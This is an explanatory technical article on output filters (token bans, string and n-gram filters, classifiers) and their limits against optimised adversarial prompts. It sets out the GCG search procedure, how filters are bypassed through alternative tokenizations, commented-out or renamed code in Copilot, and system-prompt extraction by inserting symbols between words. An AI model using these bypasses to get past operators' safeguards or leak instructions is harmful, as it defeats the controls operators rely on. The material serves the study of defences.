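# Output token filtering and its limits against optimised adversarial prompts

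## Optimised prompts, output filters and the argument for blocking

An output filter is a check outside a language model that blocks or changes what the model writes before anyone receives it. In the simplest kind, an operator lists words or phrases that must not appear, and software keeps them out of the answer.

An adversarial prompt is an input that makes a model do something its developer trained it not to do or its operator told it not to do. People write many such prompts by hand. A search algorithm produces others, called optimised prompts, by changing a string of text piece by piece, thousands of times, and keeping the changes that make a chosen answer more likely. The resulting strings often look like nonsense.

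An output filter that always blocks a certain phrase should defeat a prompt optimised to elicit that phrase, but whether it does depends on how the model generates text, exactly what the search optimises, and what the filter compares with its blocklist.

### How a model writes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software that runs the model picks one (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the text, and runs the model again. An answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds. Until the last round ends, only a partial answer is available to inspect.

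Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write $x_{1:n}$ for the tokens so far and $p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})$ for the probability of the next one. The probability of a whole continuation of $H$ tokens is then a product:

$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, each given the ones before it, the model produces the three in a row with probability 0.36. If any one of these probabilities is zero, the product is zero, and the case for banning tokens rests on this fact. The prompt is part of $x_{1:n}$, so changing it can change every probability in the chain. An attacker can therefore search for a prompt that makes a chosen continuation likely.

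### Triggers from a search

An adversarial trigger is a string, found by automated search, that makes a model behave as an attacker wants when it is added to the input. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found universal triggers for the models of their day, meaning that the same few tokens worked on inputs across a whole dataset. Anyone could copy such a trigger and use it without access to the model's internals.

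The search starts from a placeholder, such as "the the the", in front of a batch of inputs. It computes a loss, a number that is small when the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and then the gradient of that loss with respect to each trigger token's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the token inside the model. The gradient describes how the loss would change if the embedding moved a little. With it the algorithm can estimate, by one cheap multiplication per vocabulary item, what would happen if another token took that place:

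$$\arg\min_{\mathbf{e}'_i}\,[\mathbf{e}'_i-\mathbf{e}_{adv_i}]^{\top}\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_{adv_i}}\mathcal{L}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{adv_i}$ is the embedding of the current token and $\mathbf{e}'_i$ is the embedding of its replacement. The estimate is rough because swapping a word can change the embedding a lot. So the algorithm measures the actual loss on the batch for several of the best candidates at each position. It works from left to right with a beam search, which keeps a handful of the best partial triggers at each step instead of only one.

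Adding the three words "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. In a task where the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, starting the second sentence with "nobody" cut accuracy on pairs where it does follow from about 90% to 0.5% or less. This happened on three models, one of which had not been used to find the word. Triggers also made GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, produce racist text.

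Two choices in that work are relevant to filtering. For the sentiment attack, Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using sentiment words, since it would otherwise have returned something obvious like "amazing", and it found nonsense that worked instead. This is only an analogy for output filtering, because the ban applied to the prompt, but the search did get around a word list. For GPT-2, they gave up on forcing one fixed sentence, because a fluent model continues whatever the user wrote, and scored the trigger against about thirty sample statements of the same kind. The attack aimed for a type of content, so no single phrase was essential.

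### Greedy coordinate gradient

By 2023 the interesting targets were chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Zou and colleagues attacked these with a method they call greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. They aimed only at the opening of a harmful answer, something like "Sure, here is" followed by the request restated. This exact wording is the target string, and a search that scores prompts by how likely they make it has a prefix-forcing objective. A complete answer would be a poor target because many different answers would serve, and any particular one fits a single request. Aiming at "Sure" alone was too loose, since a trigger could raise its probability by changing the subject to a joke. The rest of the answer is not scored. Kolter (2023), one of the method's inventors, says in the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that it follows without further steering once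 the model has produced the opening itself.

The loss is the negative log-probability of the target string $x^{\star}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})$$

Using natural logarithms, a target with probability 0.36 has a loss of about 1.02, a target with probability 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, and an impossible target has an infinite loss. The search to lower the loss works as follows, with the settings used in the 2023 experiments.

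1. Put a placeholder suffix of 20 tokens after the request (a row of exclamation marks will do) and fix the target string.
2. Run the model on the request, the suffix and the target together, and compute the loss. The model does not have to generate anything, because the target is already there to score.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for every position in the suffix and every token in the vocabulary. For each position, shortlist the 256 tokens that the gradient marks as most likely to lower the loss.
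4. Make 512 candidate suffixes. Each differs from the current suffix in one token: choose a position at random, then a token at random from that position's shortlist.
5. Compute the true loss of every candidate and keep the candidate with the lowest.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after 500 rounds.

That comes to 256,000 candidate evaluations for one short string. GCG closely resembles an earlier method, AutoPrompt, which chooses one position per round and tries replacements only there, whereas GCG draws candidates from all positions at once. When the task was to make the open model Vicuna-7B output an exact given string, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%.

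For a universal suffix, the search adds up the losses over 25 requests, bringing in each new request only when the current suffix works on the earlier ones. It can also add up losses over several models. All of this requires access to the model's weights, which *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) calls white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read replies, so must build the attack on a stand-in model and hope it also works on the target.

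In 2023, optimised adversarial suffixes often succeeded. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful under a stated test. A single universal suffix reached 98% on Vicuna-7B and 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, on requests that were not used to optimise it. Zou and colleagues then tried suffixes built on open models against commercial ones, and counted a request as answered if any of several suffixes worked. By that count, the success rate was 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for PaLM-2, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Without a suffix, it was 8.0% for GPT-4 and lower for the others.

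### Current models

Those figures are out of date. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested ready-made GCG prompts on six models, using 100 harmful requests with 15 tries at each, and compared them with the plain requests given the same number of tries.

| Target model | Plain request, success within 15 tries | GCG prompts, success within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83% | 100% |
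| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 99% |
| Llama 2 | 7% | 42% |
| Llama 3 | 22% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 2% |

On Claude Sonnet 4, the triggers succeeded slightly less often than asking directly, though a gap of three requests in a hundred means little. The model is not safe in general, since templates that disguise the request inside another format succeeded on up to 60% of the requests when allowed 36 tries.

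Results are similar for newer models in a harder setting, prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material such as an email that the model reads while doing a job for someone else. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) optimised GCG triggers on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and tried only the ones that worked there on other models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the planted instruction less than 2% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash up to 7.7%. Larger models from the same Qwen family did so roughly 22% to 36% of the time. However, *SlotGCG* (2026), whose variant also optimises where in the prompt the trigger tokens go, reports that universal triggers built on Vicuna-7B transfer to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro at rates comparable to or higher than those from 2023. Transfer to recent commercial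 models therefore looks weak overall, but the question remains open.

An attacker who holds the weights can run the search on the target itself, where success rates vary widely. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, got 4.0% on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, with a much smaller computing budget than the original recipe. *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents redesigned the search algorithm, reached 80% on a safety model from OpenAI and 100% on a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection. The attack also depends on the gradient less than its name suggests. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient's shortlist with random tokens, the search on Qwen3-4B did about as well, at roughly 33% against 25% with the gradient.

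Most old GCG suffixes fail against recent commercial models even without an output filter. If an evaluator adds a filter to one of these models, tries the old suffixes and sees almost none succeed, the filter may have contributed nothing.

### Static and adaptive attacks

The old suffixes in that example are a static attack, because the attacker prepared them without regard to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the prompt, or runs the search, with the defence in place. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had reported attack success near zero. Two of the 12, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep a model on its user's task by marking trusted text or repeating the user's instructions. Static attacks on these two succeeded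 as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Most of the attacks that did this damage were not GCG. Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" and recommend methods that work on readable text: a second language model that proposes prompts and learns from the scores, a genetic search, or people. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that training an attacking model on GPT-5.6-Terra raised its success rate within ten tries from 6.1% to 45.0% of the prompt-injection tasks. Against the sturdier GPT-5.6-Sol, without further training, it succeeded on 7.3%. The attacker adapted to a model rather than a filter, but the results still show how much a static test can understate a determined attacker's success. The term "optimised prompt" has to cover these readable attacks as well as GCG's garbled strings.

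### Where a filter can sit

An output filter can act while the model is writing or after it has finished. A token ban acts during writing. Before the software picks each token, the ban sets the probability of every listed token to zero and redistributes that probability among the remaining tokens. The answer then continues with a token that isn't on the list instead of stopping.

A string filter searches the text of an answer for listed strings or n-grams (runs of $n$ words or tokens) and blocks any answer that contains one. It can check the complete answer or check the text as it is generated. If it checks during generation, it has to hold back a few words so that the user doesn't see the start of a forbidden phrase before the filter can detect it. An output classifier is a trained model that classifies the text of the answer as acceptable or not, without relying on a list of strings. A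 common example is Llama Guard, a language model that Meta released for moderation.

An input filter, by contrast, checks the prompt before the model processes it, and may reject a GCG suffix because it looks like gibberish. Surveys tend to sort defences into three stages. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give what it was trained to refuse), classes input filters as "pre-processing". *HE-Guardrail* (2026) describes "post-processing" defences as inspecting the response before the user gets it, which covers output classifiers and string filters on finished answers. A token ban doesn't fit properly into any of the three stages, because *SoK* uses "intra-processing" to mean checking the model's internal states or gradients for signs of an attack, and a token ban checks neither.

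### The argument for blocking

If an operator bans the token "Sure" and an attacker's target string begins with it, the first factor in the product of token probabilities is zero. The filtered model then produces the target with probability zero, and the loss is infinite, whatever suffix the attacker tries. The argument that blocking the phrase defeats the attack is therefore correct for that exact string.

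The approach has practical merits too. Comparing text with a list takes very little compute compared with running a language model. The operator can also state the rule precisely and test it in a minute, which nobody can do for a model's disposition to refuse. The check lies outside the model, so it does not rely on training that a clever prompt might undo. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching both depended on the model responding properly to the text in front of it, and an attacker who controls part of that text can influence the response. A token ban or a string filter does not read the prompt, so no prompt can change the rule it applies. An output classifier has less of this advantage because it is itself a model. Kolter reports that on the day Meta released Llama Guard, his group used GCG to find a string that made the classifier pass anything as safe.

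The argument that an attack will fail if a filter blocks a particular phrase assumes that the filter recognises the content in every form, that the attack needs the phrase, and that its absence shows that the attack failed.

An operator who wants to keep a word secret needs to stop users from learning it, and a user can learn it from any version that can be turned back into the original. The arithmetic above covers only the sequences on the list, so the premise of recognition requires the list to represent everything equivalent to its entries.

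An attack needs the blocked phrase when the phrase is what the attacker wants, as with a password. It may not need an opening such as "Sure, here is", because the attacker wants the text that follows. The search for an adversarial suffix uses the opening only to score candidates by how likely they make it. Blocking the opening also leaves the suffix's influence on all the other tokens in place.

The premise about absence concerns measurement, and jailbreak research has already used the reverse test, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed the GCG work in using this test, with a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "illegal". Tan and colleagues later scored GCG attacks on the small model LLaMA-3.2-1B and found that 68.7% succeeded when judged by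 missing refusal phrases, but 39.9% did when GPT-4o judged whether the answers were actually harmful. A phrase list can also miss successful attacks. In Kolter's live demonstration, ChatGPT wrote the tutorial it would normally refuse and added that the act was illegal, so a check for the word "illegal" would have counted the attack as a failure.

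## What a ban on a token or a string removes

An operator who wants to stop a chatbot from revealing the secret word "penguin" can ban a token, a string or a meaning. A token ban applies to the numbered vocabulary entries that the model picks from. A string ban applies to the text that software produces from those entries. A ban on a meaning covers every answer from which a user could learn the word, including "the flightless black-and-white bird that lives in Antarctica".

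The operator cares about meaning, but software can check only tokens and strings exactly. An answer can convey a banned meaning without the banned wording, even when no one is trying to evade a filter. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) planted instructions that told models to write offensive phrases. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer contained the exact phrase, ignoring capitalisation, and no refusal phrase. The models often censored or misspelled the offensive words, so the check missed some successful attacks. A string filter for the same phrases would have let those answers through.

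### One word, many token sequences

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model reads it. Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary of tokens, this method starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, and adds the joined pair as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The tokenizer then splits new text by applying the same joins in the same order, so a given text always gets the same split. The Llama 3 tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin".

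The vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which spell the same word. It still contains the single letters too, so a model could write "penguin" as seven tokens. A word of $n$ letters has $n-1$ gaps between letters, and each gap either has a token boundary or doesn't, so the number of possible splits is at most

$$2^{\,n-1}$$

"Cat" has two gaps between its letters, so it can be split in four ways: cat, c+at, ca+t and c+a+t. "Penguin" has six gaps and up to 64 splits. The true number is lower because every piece has to be in the vocabulary. For example, pe+ngui+n counts only if "ngui" is a token.

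Spaces and capitals add more token sequences. In the middle of a sentence, the first token of a word usually includes the space before it, so "penguin" after a space begins with a different token from "penguin" at the start of a line. Allowing the first token to come with or without a space doubles the maximum number of sequences to 128. Allowing "Penguin" and "PENGUIN" as well raises it to 384, and a ban on "p" followed by "enguin" removes one of these.

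Even a single letter can have more than one token. Geh and colleagues found that tokens 330 and 235317 in Google's Gemma 2 both produce the letter q, and they counted 8,381 such pairs in that model's vocabulary.

Without a ban, a model will mostly write the standard split of a word, because its training text was split that way. It can still make sense of other splits. Geh and colleagues gave three small open models fifteen multiple-choice questions with the words split in unusual ways, and accuracy fell gradually as the splits moved further from the standard one. Their experiments changed the input, so they don't measure how often a model switches to another split when a ban blocks the usual one, but such a switch could easily happen. Suppose a model has written "The secret word is p" and gives the next token these probabilities: 0.95 for "enguin", 0.02 for "eng", 0.02 for "elican" and 0.01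 for everything else. If a ban removes "enguin", the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, and "eng" rises to 0.40. After "peng" the model will almost certainly write "uin", and the user reads "penguin".

Software can close this gap by comparing text instead of token numbers. Before each step, it joins every candidate token to the answer so far and bars any that would complete the listed word. A string filter that checks the finished answer catches the word however it was split, since all 64 splits produce the same seven letters. Converting everything to lower case first lets the filter catch capitalised versions too.

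Published word bans have often been narrower. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024) describes a constraint built from a list of offensive words, each included with and without a leading space. Tokenizing the list produced 871 different tokens, and the constraint ruled out any sentence with a listed word at any position. However, it covered only the standard tokenization of each form.

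### Where the probability goes

For every token in the vocabulary, the model computes a score called a logit. The software turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing by the total. To apply a token ban, it sets the logits of the listed tokens to minus infinity. The total then gets smaller, so the probabilities of all other tokens rise by the same factor. If $B$ is the set of banned tokens and $p(B)$ their combined probability, a surviving token $x$ ends up with

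$$p'(x)=\frac{p(x)}{1-p(B)}$$

Take a model whose first token, under the influence of an adversarial trigger, is "Sure" with probability 0.90. Banning "Sure" multiplies everything else by ten:

| First token | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.90 | 0 |
| "Here" | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| "I", opening a refusal | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| All other tokens | 0.01 | 0.10 |

In this example, the ban makes a refusal ten times as likely, but "Here" is still twice as likely as "I", as it was before the ban. If "Here" leads to a compliant answer, the attack succeeds on at least 60% of tries, and an attacker who tries three times has only about a 6% chance of failing on all three. If the software always picks the most probable token instead of drawing at random, the answer begins with "Here" every time.

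If the probabilities of "Here" and "I" were swapped, the same ban would produce a refusal 60% of the time, or every time if the software always takes the most likely remaining token. The result depends on the model's second most likely token, which the operator did not select and may not know.

The timing of a ban also matters when a word takes several tokens. In the secret word example, if the model follows "The secret word is" with "p" with probability 0.90 and with "something", the start of the refusal "something I can't share", with probability 0.10, then a ban on "enguin" after "p" comes too late to affect this choice. The model still writes "p" 90% of the time, and with the numbers above it writes "penguin" through "eng" in 36% of all answers. It refuses in 10%, as before. A ban that compares text would also bar "uin" after "peng", but the model would still refuse only 10% of the time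 and would often have to turn the start of "penguin" into something else.

The result is very different if a string filter discards any finished answer that contains "penguin" and the model generates another. Under the same assumptions, 87.3% of answers contain the word in one token split or another. Refusals make up almost four fifths of the remaining 12.7%. This takes more computing time, because the model has to write about eight answers on average to get one that passes.

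A ban can also shift probability to tokens that make the original problem worse. *LingoLoop Attack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on models that read images as well as text. The attack uses gradients to alter a picture slightly so that the model's description of it becomes very long, often with loops, which wastes the operator's computing time. One common defence against loops is to ban any token that would complete a pair of tokens already used in the answer, so the list of banned tokens grows as the model writes.

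On the open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a ban on repeating any pair of tokens was meant to shorten answers, but they got longer or stayed at the 1,024-token cap, even though no pair appeared twice. The attacked pictures produced answers that reached the cap with and without the ban. Answers to an older attack rose from an average of 328 tokens to the cap, and descriptions of ordinary pictures grew from an average of 68 tokens to 207. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model, unable to reuse its normal phrasing, had to find other and longer ways to continue.

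### Two tests of banned-word lists

The best-known measurement of a word ban is in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues collected 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and asked language models to continue from the first half. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. An automatic scorer, Perspective API, rated each continuation from 0 to 1 for toxicity, defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as toxic. The main measure was the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation.

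RealToxicityPrompts tests several defences on GPT-2, including a filter that bans a list of profanity and slurs. The filter splits each listed word into tokens and, during generation, blocks the token that would complete the word. This reduced the probability of at least one toxic continuation from 0.88 to 0.81 for toxic prompts, from 0.48 to 0.43 for non-toxic prompts, and from 0.33 to 0.27 with no prompt. Training GPT-2 further on non-toxic text lowered the probability much more, to 0.59 for toxic prompts and 0.23 for non-toxic ones.

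These scores may overstate how much the word ban reduced toxicity. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity detectors rely too heavily on individual words such as swearwords. A detector with that bias should exaggerate the benefit of deleting swearwords, yet the measured improvement was still small. Some of the remaining toxicity probably came from insults and threats that contain no listed word. Some could also have come from listed words that were split or written in an unlisted form. The overall scores do not show how much each contributed.

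*Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later found a much larger effect in Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023, using prompts chosen from the earlier collection because they reliably provoke toxic text. The paper's own method uses the model's internal representation of the text so far to shift probability towards tokens that lead away from toxic language. This method lowered the average toxicity score of the worst of 25 continuations from 0.87 to 0.426. When the researchers also set the probability of 403 words from the same public list to zero, the score fell to 0.178.

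The scores for each kind of toxicity help explain why the list was more useful here. Before Ko and colleagues added the word ban, the continuations scored 0.38 for profanity and 0.18 for insults, but only about 0.02 each for threats and for attacks on someone's identity. Their method had already removed most of the hostile content, and much of what remained was swearing, which a list of swearwords can remove. The two studies' scores can't be compared directly, because the models and prompts differ and Perspective API changes over time.

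Alongside the improvement, adding the word ban raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7, which suggests noticeably less natural writing. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, in this case the larger Llama-2-70b. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting each token was, on average, as hard as choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

Both studies used ordinary web text as prompts, and nobody searched for a prompt that would get around the list. The models were also plain text predictors without the refusal training of a current chat model, and that training changes what a model is likely to write when its first choice is banned. These results therefore show how a word ban affects toxic language in older models, but they give little basis for predicting how it would affect an optimised attack on a current one.

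### The cost of a wider net

Broadening the list to catch other forms of a listed word can also block harmless text. A string filter that looks for the letters "sure" in any position, ignoring capitals, will catch "Sure, here is", but it will also block "measure", "pressure" and "leisure". Restricting the filter to whole words fixes those three, but it still blocks "I'm not sure", which does not suggest that an attack has succeeded.

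Broad token bans block more harmless words because tokens are often fragments of words. An operator who banned every token in the standard split of "penguin" would ban "p", and so block every other word that the model begins with that token. Some of the 871 tokens in the offensive-word constraint described earlier are objectionable only in combination with others, so Gehman and colleagues barred only the token that would complete a listed word. This narrower rule leaves the fragments available for harmless words, but also for other ways of writing the banned one.

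Banning a phrase also blocks harmless answers, because an opening that suits a harmful answer usually suits a recipe as well. Suppose one answer in a thousand is harmful, every harmful answer contains a listed phrase, and 5% of harmless answers contain one too. The filter then catches every harmful answer but blocks about 50 harmless answers for each harmful one. Adding other common phrases to the list makes this ratio worse unless harmful answers are much more common than one in a thousand.

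Wrongly blocked answers also affect some users more than others. Gehman and colleagues cite earlier findings that toxicity detectors overestimate the toxicity of sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". A blocklist that included "gay" because the word appears in abuse would block that sentence every time.

### How long a run to match

Operators who want to protect a longer text, such as a confidential document, usually list n-grams from it instead of single words. They must choose $n$, the number of consecutive words that counts as a match. Suppose the secret sentence is "the penguin sleeps under the old stone bridge". At $n=1$ the filter would block any answer containing "the". At $n=3$ the sentence has six runs, including "under the old", which could easily appear in an innocent answer about a tree. At $n=7$ it has only two runs, and hardly any other text would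 match them by accident.

Longer runs are also easier to break. If the model writes "beneath" instead of "under", both seven-word runs are gone and the filter passes the sentence. At $n=3$ it still finds "the penguin sleeps", "the old stone" and "old stone bridge". Changing every $n$th word leaves no run of $n$ words intact, which in a 200-word passage takes 66 changes at $n=3$ and 28 at $n=7$. Developers who use n-gram matching to remove text from training data face the same choice of $n$.

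Fu and colleagues measured the effect of $n$ on the output of an optimised attack, although the optimised input was a picture and the filter looked for repetition, not for entries on a list. The filter blocked an answer if any run of length $n$ occurred more than five times. They applied it to 50 looping answers:

| Length of run | Looping answers caught |
|---|---|
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 5 | 48% |
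| 6 | 48% |
| 7 | 36% |

This was a static test, since the attack's objective does not include the filter. The rate could not have risen with $n$, because if a run of seven occurs six times, the run of three at its start occurs at least six times too, so any answer caught at $n=7$ is also caught at $n=3$. Shorter runs will therefore always look at least as good as longer ones when judged on attacks alone. Their disadvantage would be wrongly flagging ordinary answers, since a long report can easily use "one of the" six times, but Fu and colleagues give only the share of looping answers caught.

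Even at $n=3$ the filter missed 16 of the 50, possibly because some of the loops were too long. An answer capped at 1,024 tokens, the limit in most of their experiments, has room for only five full copies of a 200-token passage, and the filter needed six. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these long loops, but it would also block more song lyrics, legal clauses and tables, which legitimately contain repetition.

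## Alternative spellings of blocked text

An alternative spelling conveys the same content as a blocked text but doesn't match the filter's list. For "penguin", it could be "pengu1n", "p-e-n-g-u-i-n" or the Finnish "pingviini".

A model may drift into an alternative spelling without any attacker, because a ban has removed the usual wording and the next most likely wording is a near-copy. A user may also ask for an alternative spelling, which works only if the model can follow the request and doesn't refuse it. A search algorithm may find a prompt that produces one, but the search usually needs the weights of the target model or of a similar one. Most of the evidence concerns drift and requests.

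### Drift under a token ban

Language models memorise parts of their training text and sometimes repeat them word for word, which can expose private data or infringe copyright. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces a token ban to stop this, called MemFree decoding. Its forbidden list is the training data, cut into runs of ten tokens. As the model writes its answer, the software blocks any token that would complete one of these runs.

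1. The model computes the probability of every possible next token, as usual.
2. The software takes the most likely token and joins it to the nine tokens before it, which makes a run of ten.
3. It looks the run up in a Bloom filter, a compact record of the runs in the training data.
4. If the Bloom filter reports a match, the software sets that token's probability to zero and tries the next most likely one. Otherwise it writes the token and returns to step 1.

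A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at zero. To add a run, the software puts it through several hash functions, each of which turns the run into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To look a run up, it checks the same positions. If any of them holds a zero, the run is certainly not in the record. If they all hold ones, the run is probably there, although other runs may have set the same bits by coincidence. So the lookup never misses a recorded run, but it sometimes reports one that isn't there. For $N$ runs and a false alarm rate $f$, the row needs

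$$m=\frac{-N\ln f}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

bits. At a false alarm rate of 1% this comes to about 9.6 bits per run. The training data here was the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Recording every run of ten tokens that occurs in it at least ten times took 1.6 gigabytes, and 10,000 lookups took about a twentieth of a second.

The test used 30,000 passages from the Pile. A model received the first 50 tokens of each passage and generated the next 50. Without the ban, the largest GPT-Neo model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly. With the ban, it reproduced four exactly. All four occur fewer than ten times in the Pile, so the record did not include them.

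The answers still contained near-copies. In one passage the ban removed "Wildlife" from the name of a government department, and the model wrote "Wildife". Elsewhere "claim" became "claims" and "Quarter" became "quarter". The software barred "said" and then "replied" before accepting "answered". When a ban removes the best token, the preceding text still makes the same content likely, so the next best token is often a fragment, a plural or a synonym.

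A model also doesn't have to change much to get past the filter. Suppose a filter forbids every run of four words from "the penguin sleeps under the old stone bridge". After "the penguin sleeps", it blocks "under", so the model writes "beneath". No forbidden run includes "beneath", so the next three words, "the old stone", pass unchanged. "Bridge" would then complete a forbidden run, but the model can write "bridges" instead. With runs of ten tokens, one change in ten is enough, and most of the 50-token continuations needed fewer than five changes.

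The ban made the copies less faithful on average. Ippolito and colleagues measured similarity to the original with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared runs of one to four words, and counted anything above 0.75 as a near-copy. With the ban, the average stayed around 0.6 regardless of model size. Many of the closest copies were lists of numbers, and some of the texts that started with a swapped word, such as the passage about "Wildife", soon diverged from the original. In 0.16% of cases, the ban made the answer noticeably more similar to the original than it was without any defence.

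Drift to an alternative spelling can bypass a ban without anyone trying, but not reliably. A chat model's next most likely output may be a refusal instead of a near-copy of the blocked text.

Even a ban on runs of ten tokens blocks some ordinary text. Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers for several standard language tasks against the Bloom filter. Among reference summaries of US legislation, 88.6% contained at least one forbidden run, often the name of a law, so a model under the ban could not have written those summaries exactly. In a Russian dataset, the figure was 99.6%. GPT-Neo's tokenizer was built for English and breaks Russian words into many small tokens, so a run of ten may cover only a few words.

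### GitHub Copilot

GitHub's Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. In 2022 it offered a string filter for finished suggestions. According to GitHub's description at the time, the filter compared each suggestion and the code around it with public code, ignoring whitespace, and hid the suggestion if it found a match or near match of about 150 characters. GitHub did not publish the exact method.

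Ippolito and colleagues tried to get a famous public function from the game Quake past Copilot's output filter. The function quickly estimates one divided by the square root of a number. When they typed its original opening lines, Copilot stopped offering a continuation. They then put a comment mark, which makes the computer ignore that line, in front of every line. Copilot wrote out the rest of the function with a comment mark on each line, and anyone can recover the original code by deleting the marks.

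Changing the names of variables worked too. When the opening used French names, Copilot continued with them and the filter let the code through. Spanish names and names with an added underscore also got past. The French version kept the distinctive middle of the function but differed at the end, where it multiplied the result by the input to give the square root itself.

In these tests, the researchers began in a changed style and Copilot continued in it without being told to disguise anything. An honest programmer who prefers French names might begin the same way. Copilot also produced near-copies from ordinary openings, with the misspelling "redistribut" in a software licence, different capitals or different spacing. The filter didn't cause these errors, because it acted only after the model had finished writing. It hid exact copies and let through suggestions that happened to contain a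 mistake.

How well a model keeps to a changed style varies. Without any filter, Ippolito and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-3 the first 100 words of 42 open-source licences and counted how often the continuation was a near-copy:

| Style of the opening | Original GPT-3 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 23 | 30 |
| Doubled spaces | 8 | 25 |
| All lower case | 14 | 25 |
| All capitals | 1 | 13 |

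The continuations followed the style of the opening. A filter that compared text exactly, including case and spacing, would have missed the altered ones.

### Asking for a changed form

The best direct test of requests concerns system prompts, the instructions that an operator places before a user's messages and often keeps secret. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), the security organisation OWASP listed system prompt leakage among its top ten risks for language model applications in 2025. The same paper describes a coding assistant, Windsurf, whose leaked instructions could help an attacker misuse a tool and steal configuration files. A paraphrase of the instructions would be enough for this attack, since the attacker needs only their meaning.

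In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) asked 11 models to repeat their system prompts. They wrote five requests by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. The system prompts came from three public collections of 500, 200 and 153. An attempt succeeded if the attacker's best guess contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order, with gaps allowed. By this test, the requests recovered most of the prompts from every model.

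The researchers then added a filter that returned an empty answer whenever the model's output shared a 5-gram with the system prompt. The success rate fell to 0% on Vicuna-13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the requests all asked for the prompt word for word. An attacker who gets only empty answers will try something else, so this result does not show that the defence is perfect.

Zhang and colleagues tested two other requests on three models. They asked the model either to put a special symbol between the words of the prompt or to encode the prompt with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The symbols defeat the filter because, when every second item is a symbol, a run of five contains at most three words of the secret. The attacker deletes the symbols afterwards.

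| Model | Prompts recovered without a filter | Prompts recovered through the filter with adapted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 53.6% to 77.8% | 0.0% to 0.2% |
| Vicuna-33B | 85.4% to 97.8% | 24.4% to 46.4% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 91.8% to 99.8% | 68.0% to 79.8% |

The ranges cover the three collections of prompts. On Llama-2-chat-70B, the filter stopped only about a quarter of the extractions that would otherwise have worked. Almost all the successes came from the added symbols, because none of the three models could apply the cipher properly. The attack was adaptive, but the researchers wrote the requests by hand and used no search.

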